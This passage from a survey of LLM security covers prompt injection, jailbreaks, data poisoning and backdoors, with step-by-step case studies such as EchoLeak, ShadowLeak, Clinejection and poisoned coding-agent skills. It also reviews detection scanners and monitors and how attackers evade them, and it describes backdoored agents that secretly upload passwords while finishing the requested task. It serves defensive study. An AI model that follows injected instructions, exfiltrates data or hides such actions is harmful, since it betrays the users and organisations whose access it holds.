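A retrieval system can exclude or downgrade unreliable sites without retraining the model. Developers can also filter these sites out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network's domains. But the network keeps adding domains, and its stories also appear on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cite the network's sites, so a claim can reach a chatbot through a site that is ranked as reliable.

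Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from Russian state media under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik are well known, so difficulty keeping up with new domains can't be the main reason. A hospital can go further than blocking particular sites and allow only sources that its staff have approved, but this leaves some questions unanswered.

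Cross-checking means comparing several documents before answering. If five forged documents and six correct ones address a question, a system that uses only five may end up with nothing but forgeries, while one that uses all eleven has a correct majority. The attacker can respond by planting more copies, so the system has to count independent sources instead of pages. Otherwise, it would count the Pravda network's 150 sites as 150 separate sources.

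In a data void, a chatbot has nothing to check a claim against. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass their warnings about data voids to chatbots, which could then tell the user that no reliable source has confirmed the claim.

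## Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A planted document that contains only false statements mainly affects the model's answers. If the document also contains instructions, the model may follow them using the user's access permissions, for example by sending a patient's record to a stranger.

### Why models follow text they were only meant to read

Only special markers in the model's input separate the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved documents. The model computes the probability of the next token from the whole input:

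P(next token | system prompt, user message, retrieved text)

The markers are tokens too, and they affect the output only as far as training has taught the model to respond to them. In post-training, developers give the model examples in which the system prompt takes priority over the user, and the user over retrieved text. This makes the model less likely to follow a document's instructions, but nothing enforces the ranking in the way that an operating system's permission check blocks every unauthorized attempt to open a file.

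Developers can't solve prompt injection by training the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow such instructions. Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's AI assistant to deal with a referral letter. The assistant should probably order a kidney function test if the letter requests one, but it should not follow a request to send the patient's full record to an unfamiliar address. The model has to infer from context which requests the doctor would approve, and the attacker writes part of that context.

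### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the visitor's input fills a blank in a fixed command. The database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, never as part of the command.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prefer real instructions, or mark which text is data, but both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. Blocking known attack phrases is not enough, because an attacker can reword an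 instruction in endless ways.

David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker doesn't have. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit the damage a confused model can do. One simple rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, the hospital assistant could open only the records a patient is allowed to see while it is reading that patient's form.

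*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists further differences between SQL injection and prompt injection. SQL injection has the same result every time and mostly affects the database, while prompt injection works only some of the time and can affect anything the application has permission to use. Prompt injection can also arrive in text, images or sound.

The NCSC's argument is about how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. Brodt and colleagues cite experimental models that encode the two differently. But even perfect separation wouldn't solve the problem of the referral letter, because the doctor wants the assistant to follow some of the letter's instructions and not others.

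### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks exploit gaps in refusal training, which changes when a model produces harmful information but doesn't necessarily remove the underlying knowledge. Developers can train on only a limited number of harmful requests, so the model may answer a request in an unusual form that is too unlike those examples.

Brodt and colleagues trace how jailbreaks have developed. Early ones told the model to disregard its instructions. Later ones asked it to play a character to whom the rules supposedly didn't apply. Others disguised the request as a picture made of text characters, or built up to it over a long conversation so that no single message looked harmful.

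People wrote most of these by hand, drawing on their sense of what might persuade the model. In 2023, researchers showed that a computer search could find strings of text that worked on many harmful requests and several models. In outline, such a search works like this:

1. The attacker chooses a score, such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing.
2. A program makes many small changes to the prompt and scores each version.
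3. It keeps the best version and repeats the process until the model complies.

If the model's weights are published, the program can use the gradient to estimate which changes will help, much as Bouaziz and colleagues did to design poison text. Otherwise, it can rely on the model's replies, and a second language model can propose the changes. An automated search can try far more versions than a person could. It can also find nonsensical-looking strings that a filter for familiar tricks would miss, though a filter for odd text might catch them.

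A particular jailbreak usually becomes less effective as developers update their models and filters, but attackers can write or search for another.

Prompt injection often doesn't require a jailbreak. Sending an email or opening a file is harmless in most conversations, so refusal training doesn't teach the model to decline these requests. The attacker has to overcome refusals only if the planted text asks for something the model wouldn't do even for its user. Brodt and colleagues call this step jailbreaking too, although the attacker isn't the user.

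### How one email could leak a company's data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way for an outsider to extract this data by sending a single email, and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the attack worked:

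1. The attacker emailed an employee. The email never mentioned AI, and its instructions read as if they were for the employee, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it through.
2. The email was long and had many headings on common office topics, such as leave and staff onboarding, each followed by the same instructions. This made Copilot more likely to retrieve some part of it, whatever the employee asked about.
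3. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieved part of the email along with internal documents.
4. Following the email's instructions, Copilot picked out the most sensitive information in its input and wrote it into the web address of an image.
5. Copilot's software normally removed links to outside sites from answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
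6. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. It would load images only from approved domains, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The service requested the image from the attacker's server, and the address of that request contained the secret.

The email also included an instruction to the reader not to mention it, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source. The employee would have seen only an answer with a broken image.

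The attacker didn't need an account at the company or a malicious attachment. The attack could reach anything in Copilot's input, including the conversation so far and every document Copilot had retrieved. "Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to click a link, but the attack still required them to ask Copilot something that brought up the email. Ravia doesn't report how often that happened.

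Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published its findings on 11 June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. They call it the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft in a working product, but the evidence comes from a demonstration by researchers. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher had already found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox and put the results in a link. The victim still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

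Aim also developed a product to block such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. But Microsoft itself rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025) uses EchoLeak as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta", three features that together let an attacker steal data:

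| Condition | In EchoLeak | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Copilot could read the employee's email, files and chats | The model has nothing secret to reveal |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Copilot read an email from outside the company | The attacker can't give the model instructions |
| A way to send data out | The browser loaded an image from an address that Copilot wrote | The secret reaches only the employee who asked |

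Reading outside content, accessing private data and sending information out are each useful features that may look safe alone. Together they are dangerous because the model can read an attacker's instructions in the outside content, find a secret in the private data and send it out. A user can create this combination without noticing by connecting an email account to an assistant that can already browse the web.

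*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes such a case, ShadowLeak. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent could read a user's Gmail and visit websites. An email contained invisible instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address with that data in it. OpenAI's servers made the request, so the victim's browser and company network might have had no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there was no evidence of real victims.

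A way to send data out is the easiest condition to overlook, because almost any web request can carry data in its address. Lists of approved destinations help only if every site on the list is safe. Brodt and colleagues describe a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in which researchers found that an approved domain had expired, bought it for $5, and could then receive customer data there. Expired domains created the same weakness in lists of training images.

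The three conditions explain data theft but not every kind of harm. If an assistant can't send anything out, an injected instruction could still make it delete a file or alter a patient's record. Many hospital assistants would meet all three conditions anyway, since they need patient records, read letters from other clinics and may search the web.

### Hidden text and images

A model may receive text that a person viewing the same document can't see. A browser shows the rendered page, but an agent's software may pass the model the underlying code. In *IPI-proxy*, Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built to test web-browsing agents. It adds instructions to real pages on their way to the agent. It can put the instructions in code comments, which browsers don't display, in text styled to be invisible, or in an ordinary paragraph.

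Brodt and colleagues describe other methods, including text in the same colour as the background and special characters that many applications don't display but models can still read. Developers can counter these methods by giving the model only what a person would see, but that wouldn't stop a visible instruction like the one in the EchoLeak email.

Some companies let their agents visit only approved websites. Chen and colleagues point out that this blocks sites the attacker owns, but not comments, wiki edits or third-party widgets on approved sites. Company tools have the same weakness. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing software projects, could make a coding agent use the developer's permissions to access sensitive data.

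Injections are also hard to filter because they can be worded in many ways. Chen and colleagues cite a public contest in which 839 people submitted 208,095 different attacks on an email assistant, an average of 248 each.

Models that accept images process them together with text, so words in a picture can act as instructions. In October 2023, researchers used barely visible text in an image to control the output of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images. An attacker can also change an image's pixels in ways that a person wouldn't notice but that affect the model's output. Some of these methods require access to the model's weights, while others require only its outputs. Researchers have also hidden instructions in sound recordings.

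### Tool descriptions

An agent needs a description of each tool to use it, so the software adds a short one to the model's input. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and whoever runs a tool's server writes the tool's description. Chu warns that a malicious server can hide instructions in this text and steal data while appearing to the agent to be an ordinary tool provider.

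A tool description typically enters the model's input as soon as the user connects the tool, even if the agent never uses it, whereas a retrieved document must first match the user's question. The tool may work perfectly, so using it wouldn't reveal malicious instructions in its description. In April 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack of this general kind, in which a malicious MCP server stole users' conversations.

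### Poisoned skills for coding agents

A skill is a package of instructions, examples and scripts that teaches an agent to do a particular job, such as editing presentations. People share skills on public marketplaces, one of which listed more than 631,000 by March 2026 and didn't require a security review. Agents treat a skill as guidance to follow, so they initially trust a malicious one more than they would a web page.

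*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that contained no suspicious instructions but had malicious code in the worked examples and settings templates that a skill normally includes. Agents tend to copy such examples into their own code and run it, so the attack can succeed without giving the agent any instructions.

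Security experts wrote 81 such skills, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced variations until there were 1,070. The goals ranged from stealing passwords to making the computer download software from the attacker's server. The researchers tested every skill on eight combinations of agent program and model in the spring of 2026, before the release of today's strongest models:

| Agent program | Model | Wrote the malicious code but didn't run it | Ran it | Test ended in an error |
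|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

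The attack got past the defences in 11.6% to 33.5% of tests, counting both kinds of failure. For comparison, Qu and colleagues put explicit commands in the skills and tested them on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the best-defended combination. The agent carried out none of the commands, but it ran the hidden code in 2.3% of tests.

The percentages include tests that crashed, which may make two of the combinations look safer than they are. Among tests that finished, Codex ran the malicious code in 9.8% of 417, and OpenHands with MiniMax ran it in 72% of 380. These rates are rough because the tests that crashed may have differed from those that finished.

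The number of payloads that ran depended heavily on the agent program. Claude Code adds permission checks, while OpenHands relied on the model to refuse. GLM-4.7 ran 26 of the payloads in Claude Code and 290 in OpenHands, and Sonnet's total rose from 25 to 115. Qu and colleagues conclude that the checks make almost no difference for a well-trained model like Sonnet, because only five payloads that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But most of Sonnet's additional payloads must have been ones it had written in Claude Code without running, so the checks probably protected its users too.

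The most successful payloads looked like routine setup work. One 479-byte file configured the computer to look for software packages on the attacker's server, and all three models in Claude Code applied it. Sonnet and GLM-4.7 ran none of the more obvious attacks there, such as opening a remote connection for the attacker. A scanner caught 90.7% of the 1,070 malicious skills. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past a model, or 2.5% of the total.

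Qu and colleagues started each test with the poisoned skill already loaded, so the results don't show how often a developer would find and install such a skill among hundreds of thousands of others. But the makers of the four agent programs confirmed four flaws that the researchers reported, and two of these had led to fixes by publication. In Codex, for example, the sandbox (a restricted area where the agent works) controlled where the agent could write files but not what those files did. A settings file in a permitted folder could therefore redirect later software installations.

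Reviewing skills and plugins before release doesn't help if the agent installs different code. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw called Plugin4Shell, which researchers disclosed in September 2026. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the reviewed version of a plugin but didn't check that the code they received matched it. This is an ordinary software flaw and, unlike prompt injection, has a complete fix.

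### Attacks that persist and spread

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name, because some attacks now work in several steps, like other malicious software. They call these attacks promptware and divide them into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.
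3. Reconnaissance: the model works out which files and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text remains available for later sessions.
5. Command and control: the model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, applications or users.
7. Action on the objective: the model steals data, spends money or runs a program.

An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues studied included more than five.

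Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence. Injected text can stay in an email or document until the system retrieves it, or it can enter the assistant's long-term memory. They expect text in memory to affect every later conversation. This is true of assistants that load all their memories each time, but the system that Pulipaka and colleagues tested retrieved only some memories for each request, and it seldom retrieved a false one when the request was unrelated.

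Command and control was rare, and only two cases worked through prompts alone. In October 2024, a researcher saved instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it check a public web page for new commands. In January 2026, researchers had Microsoft Copilot repeatedly fetch new prompts from their server during a session. An attacker with such control can change the goal after the attack has begun, so examining the original text wouldn't reveal everything the assistant might do.

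Some attacks also copy themselves. In March 2024, researchers built Morris II, an email that made an AI assistant include the same malicious text in the messages it sent. Another assistant that read one of those messages could do the same. In December 2025, a demonstration called AgentHopper spread between coding agents through shared code.

Whether such a worm grows depends on how many assistants each infected one reaches, c, and on the probability p that each of them follows the text. The average number of new infections is

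R = c × p

If an infected assistant writes to 20 others and the attack works 2% of the time, each infection causes an average of 0.4 new ones (R = 0.4) and the worm dies out. At 10%, R is 2 and the number of new infections doubles with each round. A defence can therefore stop a worm by reducing the success rate, even if some attacks still get through.

The 36 cases became more complex over time:

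| Period | Cases | Four or five stages | Moved beyond the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 8 |

This is good evidence that multi-stage attacks are possible, but weaker evidence of a trend among attackers. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish attacks more elaborate than earlier ones. They also count stages generously. For example, EchoLeak has four stages because they count an email that stays in the inbox as persistence.

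### From demonstrations to real attacks

One of the 36 cases involved real money. In November 2024, a player persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Freysa was a public game in which players paid for the chance to do this, so the transfer wasn't an ordinary theft.

A coding-agent case from February 2026 is closer to a criminal attack. Cline is an open-source coding agent, and its developers had set up Anthropic's Claude to read every new issue, such as a bug report, on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how an attacker could use this to take over Cline's releases:

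1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a software package. Installing it runs the attacker's code.
2. The machine has few permissions, but it shares a store of temporary files with the job that publishes Cline's nightly versions. The attacker's code fills this store with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine files, then puts doctored ones in their place.
3. The nightly job loads the doctored files, which steal the tokens (passwords for software) that Cline uses to publish updates.

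Only the first step is prompt injection. The other steps use older techniques, but the agent let any GitHub user start them. Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the code in every attempt.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and published it on 9 February after getting no useful reply. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong token when it replaced its passwords. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Anyone who installed it during the next eight hours also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

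OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed users' data. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs judged the overall impact low, according to The Hacker News (2026). The damage could have been far worse, because the tokens for Cline's code-editor extension, which had about five million installations, were vulnerable to the same attack until Cline replaced them.

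The attacker probably got the token through the prompt injection, but the public evidence doesn't fully prove it. Khan found signs of tampering with the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, but couldn't confirm how the attacker got in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test code before Khan published the flaw, then used the injection to steal the tokens. The AI Incident Database describes the exploit only as reported in *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026). The attacker's identity and motive are unknown, and the harmless payload is consistent with a prank, a warning or a failed crime.

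Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md in their working folder and follow the instructions in it. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, describes an attempt to exploit this in October 2026, in which the company Forever Security found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained an instruction to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security reports that it stopped the agent before any code ran, and that similar files took control of Codex and Claude Code in its own tests.

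These tests resemble other demonstrations. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes one in which Mozilla's 0DIN team attacked Claude Code through a harmless-looking code repository. The file in the Downloads folder is different because someone apparently planted it on a real customer's machine. But the account comes from a single security company, which couldn't determine how the file got there, so it is unclear whether the attacker chose this customer or spread the same file to many people.

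## Finding and removing poisoned data and backdoors

Developers can look for signs of poisoning in the training data, the finished model, and its behavior once people use it. Checking the data can stop an attack before an expensive training run, but the developer may have to find a few hundred documents among many millions. Later checks examine only one model, but the tester usually doesn't know the trigger.

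### Provenance records and hashes

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what software processed it. Adding a cryptographic hash of each file stops an attacker from swapping content after collection, as the owner of an expired domain could. If a source later turns out to be malicious, the developer can use the record to trace everything that came from it.

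Neither a provenance record nor a hash shows that the content was clean at the start. A Wikipedia snapshot that contains a malicious edit still has a valid hash. Some of the poisoned recordings in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments would have had a flawless provenance record, because the developer's own teacher model produced them.

### Filtering and deduplication

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of text. It would probably remove most of Graf and colleagues' poison, which repeated the same 40 exchanges, but little of Hu and colleagues' more varied poison.

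Filters score each document separately. Ordinary web filters remove most poisoned comments, but only because they remove most pages. A filter built to detect poison faces a different problem, which is that poison is so rare. Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and that a detector finds 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones:

| | Documents | Flagged | Not flagged |
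|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | About 248 | 2 or 3 |
| Clean | 99,999,750 | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

The share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

(250 × 0.99) / (250 × 0.99 + 99,999,750 × 0.001) ≈ 0.25%

Reviewers would therefore have to read about 400 flagged documents to find each poisoned one. The developer could instead discard everything flagged, losing only 0.1% of the clean data. That would probably stop the gibberish attack, which failed even with 100 poisoned documents. But the developer might never learn of the attack, and the clean documents lost could be mostly of one kind, such as software installation guides.

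An attacker can also get past a detector by planting more poisoned documents. If the detector catches a share r of them, the attacker must plant 250 / (1 − r) documents to get 250 through, or 25,000 when r is 99%. An attacker using comments on web pages would have to post about 630,000 instead of 6,300. A good filter can make an attack much harder even if it doesn't catch everything.

The 99% figure is hypothetical, and poison in ordinary prose is hard to detect. A fake chat transcript contains the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so a filter can search web text for them. Hu and colleagues' declarations had no such markers and looked like changelogs, manuals or forum answers. The version with the ordinary trigger didn't contain an unusual string either.

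All of those documents did contain a command pointing to the attacker's server. A developer who counted the addresses in download commands might notice one that appeared in half a million documents, but probably not one that appeared in 250. Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Screening fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning sets are small enough to check every example with a language model. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guard models (language models trained to flag unsafe content) on their poisoned agent recordings. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned examples caught, then the share of clean examples wrongly flagged.

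| Guard model | WebArena, attacker supplied recordings | τ-Bench, attacker supplied recordings | WebArena, attacker poisoned the teacher's surroundings | τ-Bench, attacker poisoned the teacher's surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
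| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

Only AprielGuard did well, and only on WebArena recordings that contained the attacker's injected instructions. Even there, it would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples in the data, and 225 had been enough for the attack to start working. The researchers think the injected instructions also manipulated some of the guard models.

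GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean τ-Bench examples because customer service recordings naturally contain addresses and card numbers. The researchers counted a poisoned recording as caught only if the guard flagged the right step. A developer who threw out every recording with any flag would remove more poison than the table shows, but would also lose about half of the clean data.

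Sending data to a web address is a normal action for an agent. Whether it is malicious depends on what the user asked for, and the guard models mostly failed to take the request into account.

Some poisoned data can get past even a filter designed with knowledge of the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. When they asked the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name its favourite in 50 differently worded questions, it named Reagan about 80% of the time, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

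The researchers then tested 11 defences on the data. Their main filters caught every example of a standard attack with a conspicuous trigger word, but less than 6% of this poisoned data. One filter was a language model that had been told the target and exactly how the attack worked. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the Reagan figure to 60% for GPT-4.1 and 24% for its smaller version. Draganov and colleagues don't know which features of the text transmit the preference, but they suspect subtle patterns of wording that models associate with the target. That would explain why no single example looks wrong.

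However, most of these datasets were entirely poisoned. Success also depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Mixing a suspect dataset into a much larger clean one should therefore weaken this attack, but it may not weaken a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned examples.

### What leading laboratories disclose

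Outsiders can't test the leading companies' unpublished data filters with planted documents, as they can the filters for Dolma 3 or FineWeb.

The companies do study the threat. For example, Anthropic staff worked on the 250-document experiments and on Hu and colleagues' backdoor. But Hu and colleagues used public data and open-source training software, so their results don't show how Anthropic screens the data for its own models.

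Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its AI platform. The scan looks for harmful code in a model's files. It wouldn't find a backdoor learned in training, because that kind of backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

To judge a company's data checks, outsiders would need to know what share of planted test documents the checks catch, how much clean text they discard, and whether the testers could adapt those documents to evade the checks.

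### Clean post-training and targeted removal

Backdoors often survive ordinary post-training on clean data, but more specialised training can remove them more effectively. *Latent adversarial training* disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

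A method that removes one kind of backdoor may fail on another. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different phases of fine-tuning and found that a defence built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA started in 2019. It describes removing backdoors completely without damaging normal performance as an unsolved problem, because weaknesses may remain after a repair that appears to work.

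### Why capability tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor affects a model's benchmark score only if the test inputs contain its trigger. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) used the year as a trigger. Its agents, with 4 and 8 billion weights, worked normally until the date in the system prompt reached 2026. From then on, they uploaded the user's passwords in at least 99.6% of tests. A benchmark run with an earlier date would not reveal the backdoor, and the larger agents' average score on 18 benchmarks stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's.

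Even a test that includes the trigger might miss the backdoor if it scores only the requested work. In 95% to 97% of triggered cases, the agent also made the tool call that the user wanted, and its reply didn't mention the upload.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that an attacker can use too many poisoned examples. When these outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models uploaded passwords even without the trigger, which makes the backdoor much easier to notice. Of the 27 models trained this way, 20 did so in more than 2% of tests.

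### Scanning a finished model

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the opening markers of a chat, and has it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Some of the output repeats training examples, including the trigger.
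2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from normal. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

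The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence:

| Model family | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
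| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 36 (88%) |

The other six models wrote insecure code after the trigger, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5.5% chance of passing all 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). On a public site where backdoors are rare, a scanner with that error rate would flag far more clean models than backdoored ones.

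The test conditions also favoured detection. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-sentence backdoor were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easy to memorise, whereas Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their pretraining data. The triggers were fixed strings, and an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that only resemble the trigger. Microsoft also says that the scanner can't check models whose weights are secret, and that the company hasn't tried it on models that accept images.

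Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor that responded to enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Their method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In all eight backdoored models they tested, prompts related to the trigger ranked higher by this difference than chance would predict. The method doesn't require a fixed trigger, but it gives auditors a list of suspicious topics to investigate and doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor. The test prompts deliberately included some topics close to the triggers, so a less suitable set could miss them.

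Another approach is to identify the trigger from the weights, without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared a fine-tuned model with its original and measured how strongly the changes in the early layers acted on each token, using clean fine-tunes of the same original as a baseline for normal changes. The top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models.

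An attacker who knew the method could defeat it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, the method found neither of the two backdoors, which still worked every time. Finding a trace of the trigger also didn't show how to remove the backdoor. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack's success rate at 97%.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones. Searching for an input that sets off the backdoor was more successful in TrojAI but took far more computation. Their report also describes "natural" Trojans, harmful shortcuts that a model picks up from clean data, so a scanner can find a real weakness that nobody planted.

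There may also be no general way to find backdoors. Khilar cites proofs that someone who directly constructs the weights of certain neural networks can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will find. These proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison the training data.

### Monitoring a model in use

A monitor can watch the model's internal activity or its actions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading internal activity have separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly in models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. But such a monitor can fail outside the conditions it was set up for. Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model, then flags tasks that activate those directions unusually strongly.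 It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in τ-Bench and 100% in WebArena, because the clean data used to define "normal" differed too much from the test tasks.

Monitoring the agents' actions gave mixed results in the same study. Two lightweight guard models didn't prevent the attacks. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action without a false alarm, while the larger GPT-5 caught 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless cases.

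Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with a two-stage monitor. A small classifier checks each tool call in about 4 milliseconds, and a language model then reads the conversation to judge the calls that the classifier marks as critical. On 10,007 calls, the recommended version caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. At the lower rate, an agent that made 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still cause about 17 false alarms. All the malicious calls in the test were the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for other attacks.

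Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, because a compromised agent must eventually issue the attacker's command, whatever the trigger. Such checks don't help when the answer itself is harmful. For example, a model poisoned to favor one company's drug may never make a suspicious tool call.

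## Defences against prompt injection and how they fare

Developers can defend an agent by training the model to give less weight to instructions in documents, screening documents before the model reads them, or limiting what the agent can do afterwards. Many defences of the first two kinds looked nearly perfect against fixed lists of known attacks, then failed against attackers who adapted. Limits on actions have held up better, but they also stop agents from finishing many legitimate tasks.

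### Training models to rank instructions by source

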